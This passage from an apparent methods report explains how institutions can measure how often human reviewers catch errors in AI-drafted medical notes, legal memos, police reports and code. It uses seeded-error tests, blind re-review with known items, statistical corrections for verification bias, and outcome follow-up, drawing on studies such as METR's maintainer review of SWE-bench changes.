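Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Since 18 of the 20 doctors trusted the drafts and 19 sent at least one flawed reply, at least 17 did both. A hospital that surveyed these doctors instead of testing them would have concluded that the tool was working well.

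Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less watchful, which is one way automation bias can develop. But every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

The result may also not match ordinary practice closely. Knowing they were in a study may have made the doctors more careful, but the absence of real patients may have made them less careful. In their own clinics, they would know some of the patients and have to fit the messages around other work. The experiment is good evidence that practising doctors can miss dangerous errors in a plausible draft, but doctors at another clinic may not miss two thirds of them.

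### When review does remove errors

Other studies have found that review helps a great deal. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a literature review on AI note-taking, credits human review with cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes "from 63.6% to 7.8%". These figures, from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

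Zhou and colleagues compared 217 notes, which 144 doctors had dictated in 2016, with careful transcripts of the recordings. They checked each note at three stages and did not plant any errors.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
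| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came before the doctors saw the notes. The transcriptionists, whose only job was to correct the text, cut significant errors by 91%. The doctors then roughly halved what was left. Their task was harder because the obvious mistakes were already gone. Still, a clinic that removes the transcriptionists and relies on doctors' signatures can't expect a fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

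Some doctors may not have read the notes at all. Where a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. In one error that survived all three stages, the doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours *as needed*, but the signed note left out "as needed".

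Speech-recognition software also makes many errors that look like nonsense, such as writing that a patient was "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. Fluent AI-written prose gives the reviewer fewer clues like these.

In a smaller study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without AI and then by editing AI drafts. Editing AI drafts cut the median writing time from 69.5 seconds to 32. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

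These doctors had an advantage that reviewers seldom have, because they had written up the same cases themselves, with only an hour's break before they edited the drafts. The result also concerns a single error. The audit found six omissions too. The researchers compared these with the notes written without AI, which left out the same items 58% of the time, but they didn't report how often the doctors put the missing items back into the AI drafts.

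The studies suggest that reviewers do best when they know the case well or compare the text with its source, as the transcriptionists did. The doctors in Biro's experiment needed a different skill, noticing that a reasonable-sounding reply was medically wrong. No study has given all these tasks to the same reviewers, so this explanation is a guess.

### How often to plant errors

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In baggage X-ray experiments, they miss a larger share of threats when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When threats are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that an image is clear.

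One explanation is that rarity changes how much suspicion people need before they object. Suppose that each draft arouses some level of suspicion, and that the reviewer stops any draft above a certain threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound drafts and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart:

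*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The gate in the first section caught 33% of flawed drafts and stopped 2% of sound ones, so *d*′ = −0.44 − (−2.05) = 1.61. If a test with many planted errors makes the same reviewers more suspicious, they might catch 50%, but they would then also stop about 5% of sound drafts, and *d*′ would still be 1.61. A clinic that counted only the catches would think its reviewers were better than they are on an ordinary day.

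*XRIndex*, which describes a test of how well people spot security threats in X-ray images, cites experiments in which the rarity of threats moved the threshold without changing *d*′. But in the work on eye movements, people also looked at fewer objects in each image when threats were rare. Similarly, a doctor who expects a note to be correct may stop reading before reaching the wrong dose, and a different threshold would not help the doctor catch it.

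So planted errors should be about as rare as serious errors in real drafts. In the British survey, 44% of the doctors said they found errors in 10% to 30% of AI notes, but about half of all users called the errors insignificant or minor. Serious errors are presumably rarer than that, and much rarer than the four in 18 that Biro's doctors saw. Doctors' catch rate in practice could therefore be lower than 33%.

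The test takes a long time when planted errors are rare. If 2% of drafts contain one, the clinic needs 5,000 drafts to plant 100. A clinic that can't wait that long could plant errors in a larger share of drafts, as long as it treats the resulting catch rate as probably too high.

### False bombs in airport scanners

Airports have an established form of this test, called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener gets feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Many airports also use the software to make threats seem more common, so that screeners keep looking for them. Under European Union rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

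At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the false threats inserted into X-ray images of baggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 of its screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images looked. After correcting for the mix of images in the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the false object seemed to pass through a real one, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. Among threats placed with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those placed in bags.

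Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would find. Screeners might even learn to look for signs of editing instead of bombs. The scores can still help compare screeners, because those who do well on false threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

Reviewers may also be able to tell that an error in a document was planted. The drafting system might always write "5 mg" while the tester types "5mg", or every planted error might be in the last paragraph. Before the test, the clinic could show 20 planted errors and 20 natural ones to colleagues who aren't taking part, and ask which are which. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the planted errors need more work.

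### The flying squirrel in the police report

Axon sells police forces Draft One, an AI system that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer then edits and approves the draft. Axon's product manager told OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024) that the software could "sprinkle in obvious errors", which officers would have to remove before submitting the report. One example was a flying squirrel entering the scene, according to *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union.

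Few forces seem to have wanted it. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes documents showing that police agencies had switched off another safeguard, the features that disclose which reports AI wrote. If each force can decide whether to test its own reviewers, the forces with the most careless reviewers may have the least reason to do so.

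The squirrel would also be a weak test, because an officer who skims the page will notice it without checking anything against the recording. Real errors can be more plausible. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe an Australian case in which Draft One reported that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the recording, she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while trying out the software on a past case.

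A police force could plant that kind of error in a proper test, using closed cases and the original recordings. An officer can catch the squirrel just by reading the page, but removing the false threat shows that the officer compared the page with the evidence, which matters far more to the person facing charges.

The force couldn't easily learn from ordinary reports instead, because Draft One doesn't keep its first drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the draft disappears once the officer copies the text and closes the window. Nobody can then count the errors officers corrected. A California bill, SB 524, proposed that police keep the first draft for as long as the final report.

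### Consent and withdrawal

Reviewers should know that they may receive planted errors. The clinic can tell them some months ahead that it will test at unannounced times during the year, and who will see the results. This keeps secret which drafts contain planted errors without deceiving anyone about the test. Some reviewers will become more careful for a while after the announcement, which the clinic can check for by comparing how often they edit ordinary drafts before and after it.

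It is harder to decide whether to discipline people based on their individual results. Airports attach consequences to low scores, which gives screeners a reason to take the test seriously but also to warn each other when a false threat appears. In a clinic, each doctor may see only three or four planted errors a year, far too few to judge anyone fairly. A clinic would do better to report results for the whole group and give each doctor private feedback on the errors they missed.

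The test also puts patients at risk, because a false allergy in a real record could injure someone. The tester can't rely on retrieving the note after the doctor signs it, because another doctor could see the planted error before then. Zhou and colleagues mention that other staff could read unsigned notes, and that some notes stayed unsigned for weeks or months.

A built-in block on unread drafts may fail too. EFF reports that at least three times, a software bug let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards against submitting unread reports. If reviewers copy text into another system, as many officers do, withdrawing the original won't remove the copy.

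The safest test therefore uses invented patients or closed cases in a separate copy of the software that can't send anything out. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages in an isolated system like this. However, reviewers may realise it is a test. If the clinic uses its live system, the software should divert each planted draft as soon as the reviewer presses "approve", and two people should check every day that the number diverted matches the number planted.

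### How certain the catch rate is

Suppose that the clinic plants 30 errors and its doctors catch ten. The catch rate is 33%, but with so few errors, luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is 19% to 51%. With 100 catches out of 300, it would be 28% to 39%.

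The ranges for each type of error are wider still, as in this invented example.

| Planted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented examination | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Wrong dose | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Missing allergy | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| All | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19–51% |

The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors the tester chose. In Biro and colleagues' scribe test, about 70% of the errors were omissions. If 70% of the clinic's real errors were omissions and the other two types made up 15% each, its catch rate would be 0.70 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.15 × 30%, or about 21%. The clinic should therefore weight its results by how common each type is in real drafts.

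These intervals assume that every catch is independent, but careful doctors catch more errors than hurried ones. Three doctors reviewing ten planted errors each therefore provide less information than 30 doctors reviewing one each. A standard adjustment divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per doctor and *ρ* measures how similar one doctor's results are to each other. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 30 errors count as about 11, and the interval widens to 13% to 62%. Even that may be too narrow, because three doctors are too few to estimate *ρ*.

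Repeating the same errors causes a similar problem. Biro's 20 doctors caught an error in about 27 of 80 chances, which gives an interval of 24% to 45% if all 80 were independent. But the study used only four different errors, and another four could have produced a quite different rate. In the Seoul study, five catches out of six give an interval of 44% to 97%, which applies only to the invented splint and dressing.

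A clinic that wants to know whether training has helped needs far more data. It would need to plant roughly 370 errors before the training and 370 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 33% to 43%.

A seeded test can also help to fill the gap in the approval log that the first section described. The log gives the approval rate *a*, and the test estimates the catch rate *c* and the false rejection rate *r*. Rearranging the earlier equation then gives the share of drafts that are seriously flawed:

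*p* = (1 − *a* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*).

In this formula, *p* has the same meaning as in the first section. With *a* = 94.9%, *c* = 33% and *r* = 2%, the formula gives 10%, as it should. This estimate is uncertain because the catch rate is uncertain. If the true catch rate were 19%, then 18% of drafts and 16% of approved documents would be flawed. If it were 51%, the figures would be 6% and 3%. The calculation works only if corrections are logged as stops and planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones.

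### Errors that nobody thought to plant

That last assumption is doubtful, because the clinic builds its list from errors that somebody has already noticed. The list leaves out errors that doctors, patients and auditors all overlook, which are probably the hardest to catch. Zhou and colleagues had two people search a sample of the dictated notes for errors, and each missed about 22% of those the other found. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch a larger share of planted errors than of natural ones.

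A seeded test can't measure harm either, because testers must withdraw every error before it can affect anyone, so the clinic still has to estimate the harm weights. If reviewers miss a planted wrong dose, the test can't show whether it would have injured the patient or whether a pharmacist would have queried it the same afternoon.

The list also goes out of date. After the supplier updates it, the drafting system may stop inventing examinations and start attributing a relative's illness to the patient. Reviewers could then keep catching the invented examinations planted in the notes while missing every one of the new errors. To keep the list current, someone has to read a sample of recently approved notes in full and look for errors that aren't on it.

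## Reviewing approved and rejected work again, blind

Someone who reads a sample of approved notes in full can find errors that nobody thought to plant. That reader's judgment also needs checking, because a strict reader will reject sound notes and a hurried one will repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. Reading only approved notes can't show what share of the bad drafts the first review caught, or how much sound work it rejected. A blind re-review can check the reader's judgment and measure both if it covers approved and rejected notes and includes some documents of known quality.

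### Running the second review

A law firm could re-review a quarter's memos in six steps.

1. List every draft that reached a partner, and record whether the partner approved it unchanged, corrected it or rejected it.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and note how large the whole group was.
3. Remove the verdict, the author's name, tracked changes and anything else that shows who or what wrote the draft.
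4. Mix in memos that the firm already knows to be good, and some that it knows to be seriously flawed, such as the seeded drafts from the last section.
5. Give the memos to lawyers who know more about leases than the partner did, or who have three hours for each memo instead of twenty minutes.
6. Have each lawyer decide whether the memo is seriously flawed, and write down why, before talking to anyone else.

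Drafts that a partner corrected need to be reviewed in two versions, the AI system's original and the one the partner signed, by different lawyers. If the original is seriously flawed and the signed version isn't, the partner caught the flaw.

The lawyers shouldn't work from the gate's checklist, because they would then miss whatever it leaves out. They may also recognise AI prose by its style, whatever the firm removes. The firm can ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each memo, and trust the results less if they guess well.

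### METR's test with software maintainers

The best worked example is a study published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a change to the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In the project itself, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. A maintainer's review is slower than running the tests, but it draws on far more knowledge of what the project needs.

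METR recruited four maintainers from three projects to judge 296 changes written by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers saw several solutions to the same problem in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

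The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had once been judged good enough to merge. Without these changes for comparison, METR would have attributed every rejection to the AI agents. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by the human baseline:

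adjusted rate = approval rate / 68%.

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below.

According to METR's summary, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment. The two gaps allow a rough check of this figure. They imply that about 58% of the agents' changes passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all changes, or 33% after the adjustment. On those averages, maintainers would refuse 61% of the test-passing changes without the adjustment and 42% with it.

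The baseline is the least certain number in the calculation because it comes from only 47 human changes. The plausible range around 68% is 54% to 80%, so an approval rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A firm that copies the design should probably spend more of its reviewers' time on work already known to be good than METR did.

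### Why the maintainers refused

METR asked reviewers for the main reason they rejected each change. Some changes didn't solve the problem, and others solved it but broke something else in the project. In a third group, the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's standards. A user of the software would notice the first two kinds of failure immediately. Poor style mostly slows down the next programmer, so an auditor who counts seriously flawed work should report style problems separately.

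The distinction also affects how to interpret progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many changes moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. METR also found that the gap between the test pass rate and the rate at which maintainers would merge changes was widening by 9.6 points a year. The evidence for this is thin, because the figure falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the leading model at each date.

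The models METR tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The human changes had already been revised in response to comments, so the 68% measures how strict the maintainers were and is little evidence of how good people's first attempts are.

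The maintainers also worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. If they approved any of those changes because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

### When second reviewers miss flaws too

Dividing by the baseline is correct only if the second reviewers never approve flawed work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a more general correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to AI models that grade answers. It is the last section's formula for the share of flawed drafts, rewritten for sound work:

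*g* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here *g* is the true share of sound work, *a* is the share of work that the second reviewers approve, and *s* and *f* are the shares of known-good and known-bad items that they approve. When *f* is zero, the formula is METR's adjustment. If METR's maintainers would have approved 10% of bad changes, an approval rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were sound, from (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), instead of 50%.

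Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the known items between good and bad. Their formula for the variance of the estimate weights errors on known-good items by *g*² and errors on known-bad items by (1 − *g*)², where *g* is the share of work that is good. If 90% of a firm's memos are sound, those weights are 0.81 and 0.01, so most of the effort should go into known-good memos. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how many more to add.

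The correction fails when the second reviewers can hardly tell good work from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the difference between *s* and *f* shrinks. If reviewers approve 68% of the good items and 58% of the bad ones, an error of one point in *a* moves the estimate by ten points. At the extreme, a judge may flag nothing, and its approvals then give no information about the work. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested AI judges on agents that handle customers' transactions, reports this for one batch and concludes that no reweighting could recover the true number of failures.

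The known items must also be as hard to judge as the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, using error rates measured on 164 pairs. None of those 164 pairs had two human-written comments, and the paper calls its assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. A firm would make the same assumption if its known-good memos were all about simple leases but the sample included commercial disputes.

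### Weighting the samples

The next mistake is easy to make even when the reviewers are perfect. Suppose a gate approves 900 items and rejects 100, and the auditor has 90 of the approved items and 50 of the rejected ones reviewed again.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 900 | 100 |
| Items reviewed again | 90 | 50 |
| Seriously flawed in the sample | 9 | 30 |
| Estimate for the whole pile | 90 | 60 |

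The auditor's sample contains half of the rejected pile and a tenth of the approved pile. The auditor has found 39 flawed items in it, of which the gate had rejected 30 and approved 9. Each flawed item in the rejected sample stands for two in the full pile, and each one in the approved sample stands for ten. That makes 60 flawed items among the rejections and 90 among the approvals, so the gate caught 60 of 150, or 40%. Without the weighting, the catch rate would appear to be 30 of 39, or 77%.

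Sampling the piles at different rates is sensible, because an auditor would learn very little about the rejected pile from ten items. The auditor then has to weight each pile's results by its share of all the work. Pooling the results without weights works only when the rates are equal, as when 90 approved and 10 rejected items come from piles in a nine-to-one ratio.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Patients with a worrying scan usually have a biopsy, while few of those with a normal scan do, so most of the cancers that the scan missed stay out of the data. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer.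 Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If those patients are representative of their scan groups, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers among all 500 patients, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes described this correction in 1983, but studies still have verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

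The bias also makes gates look too strict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results overstates the share of cases a test finds and understates the share of healthy people it clears. In the example, 20 of the 50 rejected items and 81 of the 90 approved ones were sound. Pooling the two samples gives a false rejection rate of 20 in 101, or 20%, but weighting them by group size gives 40 in 850, or 5%.

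Even the weighted catch rate depends heavily on a few items. Cronin and Vickers show that if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected figure would have risen from 77% to 87%. Likewise, if the second reviewers had found six flawed approvals instead of nine, the gate's catch rate would be 50%. With nine flawed approvals in 90, the true rate of flaws among approved items could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which puts the catch rate between 27% and 55% even if the figure for rejected items were exact. Most of the extra reading should therefore go to approved work, although it will turn up few flaws per hour.

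Harsh second reviewers also distort the result. If they reject 5% of the known-good items, about half of the flaws they reported in the approved sample may be false alarms, and the corrected catch rate rises from 40% to 55%. The flaws they miss don't affect this figure if they miss the same share in the approved and rejected work. But they probably miss more in the approved work, where a first reviewer has already missed every flaw, and that would make the true catch rate lower.

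### Sound work that gates reject

Rejecting the 40 sound items also does harm. A tenant may wait another week for a correct memo, and the rejections may train a drafting system to avoid things it did right.

Automated tests also make this kind of error. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the benchmark that METR used. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

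Some of the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected code that worked. In a case described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests let incomplete work through. The engineers gave this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

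The 30% is a share of tasks, not a false rejection rate. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. The engineers called 249 tasks broken, which leaves only 482, so those models must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. OpenAI also re-examined only the tasks its filter had flagged, so the count omits any broken tasks among the other 445.

OpenAI had an interest in the result because, according to The Decoder, one of its systems had scored 31 on this benchmark and 64 to 84 on others. But months earlier, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had described one person's audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

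These faults matter for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would also refuse any change that failed the tests. METR checked 27 problems, not chosen at random, and found one (4%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 35.5% of 138 audited problems from the same benchmark had tests that were too strict. OpenAI had picked those 138 because one of its models kept failing them, so they would include more problems with overly strict tests than a random sample. The true rate for METR's problems is probably between the two figures. METR's main result changed little when it corrected for its own 4%.

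### Reviewers who know the question best

Sometimes the best second reviewers can't be blind. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

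They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could exist. Someone who has spent months on a question notices a leap like that quickly, but a conference reviewer with a few hours might not.

These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection before review, and a second AI system produced similar faults on one of the questions. Still, the experiment covers only two questions.

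The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, because both papers deserved rejection, they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Giving it a few strong human-written papers in the same format would have helped to answer this.

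Kirgis and colleagues also explain why passing blind review once proves little. AI papers take little effort to produce, so a developer can submit many to a conference and publicise the one that gets in. The random sample in the second step of the procedure guards against this, as long as it is drawn from a list that includes the rejected work.

### Legal memos and medical notes

Memos and notes don't come with tests, so finding known-good items takes more work than it did for METR. The firm can't treat a memo as known-good just because it never caused trouble, since the landlord may have given in. The firm could have two lease specialists build each known-good memo, checking it against the lease, the client's emails and a fresh search of the case law. The second reviewers should judge every memo by the law on the day the partner signed it, or they will blame the partner for missing a later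 decision.

In a clinic, a checker can compare a signed note with the recording line by line, correct it, and use the result as a known-good item. Doctors rarely reject a note outright, so there may be no rejected notes to sample. The checker can instead compare notes that were signed unchanged with notes that were edited before signing, but the clinic has to keep the AI system's first drafts to make this possible.

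Questions about physical findings still have to go to the doctor who saw the patient. A third person should ask them, without revealing what the second reviewer thought. Someone must also hold the key that links each anonymous note to its patient. If a reviewer finds a wrong dose in a signed note, the key holder must have the record corrected the same day, even if doing so breaks the blinding.

Both institutions should check approved and rejected work in the same way, rather than having a specialist study the rejected memos and counting an approved memo as sound if the client never complained. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes the same shortcut in a study of a physical test for broken elbows. Patients who failed the test were due to have an X-ray, while those who passed got a phone call about a week later. However, 181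 of the patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues recalculated the results from X-rays alone, the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

They also stress that the weighting assumes the re-read items were chosen at random from each pile. If a clinic re-reads only the approved notes that patients have complained about and scales up the result, its gate will look worse than it is.

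### When the second reviewers disagree

Experts often disagree about the same document. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two committees that did not know about each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

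One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. So if a firm's second reviewers reject half of the memos it approved, this doesn't show that half are flawed, because two equally good reviewers might disagree that often. The firm can only tell strictness from error by using the known items.

Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a case exists or which dose the doctor prescribed. Once each reviewer has recorded a verdict, they can settle these by checking the source together. OpenAI's engineers similarly formed their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disputed cases on for further review.

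Other disagreements are about where to draw the line, so it helps to let reviewers mark a case as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as close calls, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so adding reviewers won't always bring agreement.

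In that case the institution should report a range. Suppose two lawyers read each of the 90 approved items from the earlier example. Both find a serious flaw in 6 of them, and only one does in another 6. If the estimate for the rejected pile stays at 60, the catch rate is 50% when both lawyers must find a flaw for it to count and 33% when one is enough. A repair that raises the catch rate under both rules has probably worked. If it raises the rate under only one rule, the lawyers first need to agree on what counts as a serious flaw, and what happened to the tenants who followed the disputed memos may help them decide.

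## Following approved work to its effects on people

Two lawyers who disagree about whether an approved memo was seriously flawed can at least find out what happened to the tenant who followed it. Several methods can do this for many documents, and they differ mainly in how well they separate the effect of each document from everything else that happened to the person who followed it.

### Complaints and corrections

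The cheapest method is to log every complaint, legal claim and later correction, trace each one to the document behind it, and divide the total by the number of documents approved in the same period. This rate tracks harm only if the share of harmed people who complain stays constant.

Suppose 40 of a firm's 1,000 clients are harmed one year and one in ten of them complains, making four complaints. The next year 60 are harmed, but the new AI memos are worded so confidently that most of them blame the landlord, and only one in 20 complains. Complaints fall by a quarter, to three, while harm rises by half. Correction counts have the same weakness, because a clinic whose doctors often reread old notes will correct more of them.

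Success stories, like complaints, don't show how often a tool helps or fails. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Her story shows one way the tool can help, just as a complaint can reveal an unforeseen kind of error. Researchers had already tested this tool in a randomised trial by then.

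### Following a random sample

A firm gets a much better estimate by choosing approved memos at random and following up with those clients whether or not they complained. It might draw 300 of last year's memos and decide in advance which outcome to measure and when. Someone who doesn't know who wrote or approved the memos would then phone each client six months after the advice. If 12 of the 300 had a bad outcome, the rate is 4%, with a plausible range of 2.3% to 6.9%.

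This assumes that the clients who answer resemble those who don't. A tenant who lost her home may well have changed her phone number too. If the firm reaches only 240 of its 300 clients and 12 of them were harmed, the rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the missing clients were harmed, to 24%, if all of them were. The firm should report both limits, then try especially hard to reach a random sample of the missing 60.

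Even complete follow-up can't show how many of the bad outcomes the memos caused, since some tenants would have faced an unexpected bill after perfect advice. Last year's clients are a poor comparison because rents, landlords and the law may have changed.

### Why rejected work has no outcome

Nobody acts on a rejected memo, so its effects can't be compared with those of an approved one. Review decisions therefore determine which cases have outcomes to observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. It is harder to fix than verification bias, because an auditor can reread a rejected memo but can't observe what would have happened to a tenant who never received it.

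The problem is most serious when an institution wants to replace its reviewers. Suppose partners saw 100 memos with quality scores between 60 and 70, approved 80 and stopped 20. Four of the 80 clients, or 5%, were harmed. A supplier offers an automated gate that would have approved all 100, and predicts that five clients would have been harmed. But the partners may have stopped those 20 memos for reasons that the score doesn't include, such as a client sounding confused on the phone. The true number could be anywhere from four to 24, and the firm can't narrow that range from its records.

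The firm can follow people instead of documents by recording outcomes for everyone who asked for advice. This includes a tenant whose memo was stopped, since she will still get a later memo or decide on her own, and the firm can record what happens to her. It can then look for cases in which drafts were sent or stopped almost at random.

### Cases on either side of a pass mark

Suppose that memos scoring 70 or more go straight to the client, while a lawyer rewrites the rest. A memo that scores 69 is hardly different from one that scores 70, so the two clients should have had similar prospects apart from the rewriting. The firm records outcomes for everyone whose memo scored within a few points of the mark, fits one line to the outcomes above 70 and another to those below, and measures the gap where the lines meet the mark:

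effect of skipping the rewrite = harm rate just above 70 − harm rate just below 70.

If the fitted line for harm rates reaches 6% at the cutoff from the scores above it and 4% from the scores below it, sending drafts out unrewritten adds two harms per 100 clients. The lines are needed because memos with better scores may lead to better outcomes regardless of rewriting.

The method assumes that nobody can precisely control which side of the mark a memo falls on. AI drafting makes this doubtful. A tool that rewords each failed memo until it scores 70 will produce a cluster of weak memos just above the mark, and so will a lenient verifier who rounds 69 up. The firm can check by counting the memos at each score. If 40 memos score 69 and 110 score 70, it should abandon the comparison. The comparison also fails if something else changes at 70, such as the fee.

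Even a sound result applies only to memos near the pass mark. The discharge letter with the doubled dose, described in the section on training, scored 0.90, far above any likely pass mark, so this design would never have found it. The design is better suited to deciding where to set the pass mark.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

Many review processes don't produce a score but share the work among several reviewers on a rota. If each memo goes to whichever partner is free, chance decides whether a client gets a lenient or a strict one. The firm can then compare all the clients assigned to the lenient partner with all those assigned to the strict one, including clients whose memos did not pass.

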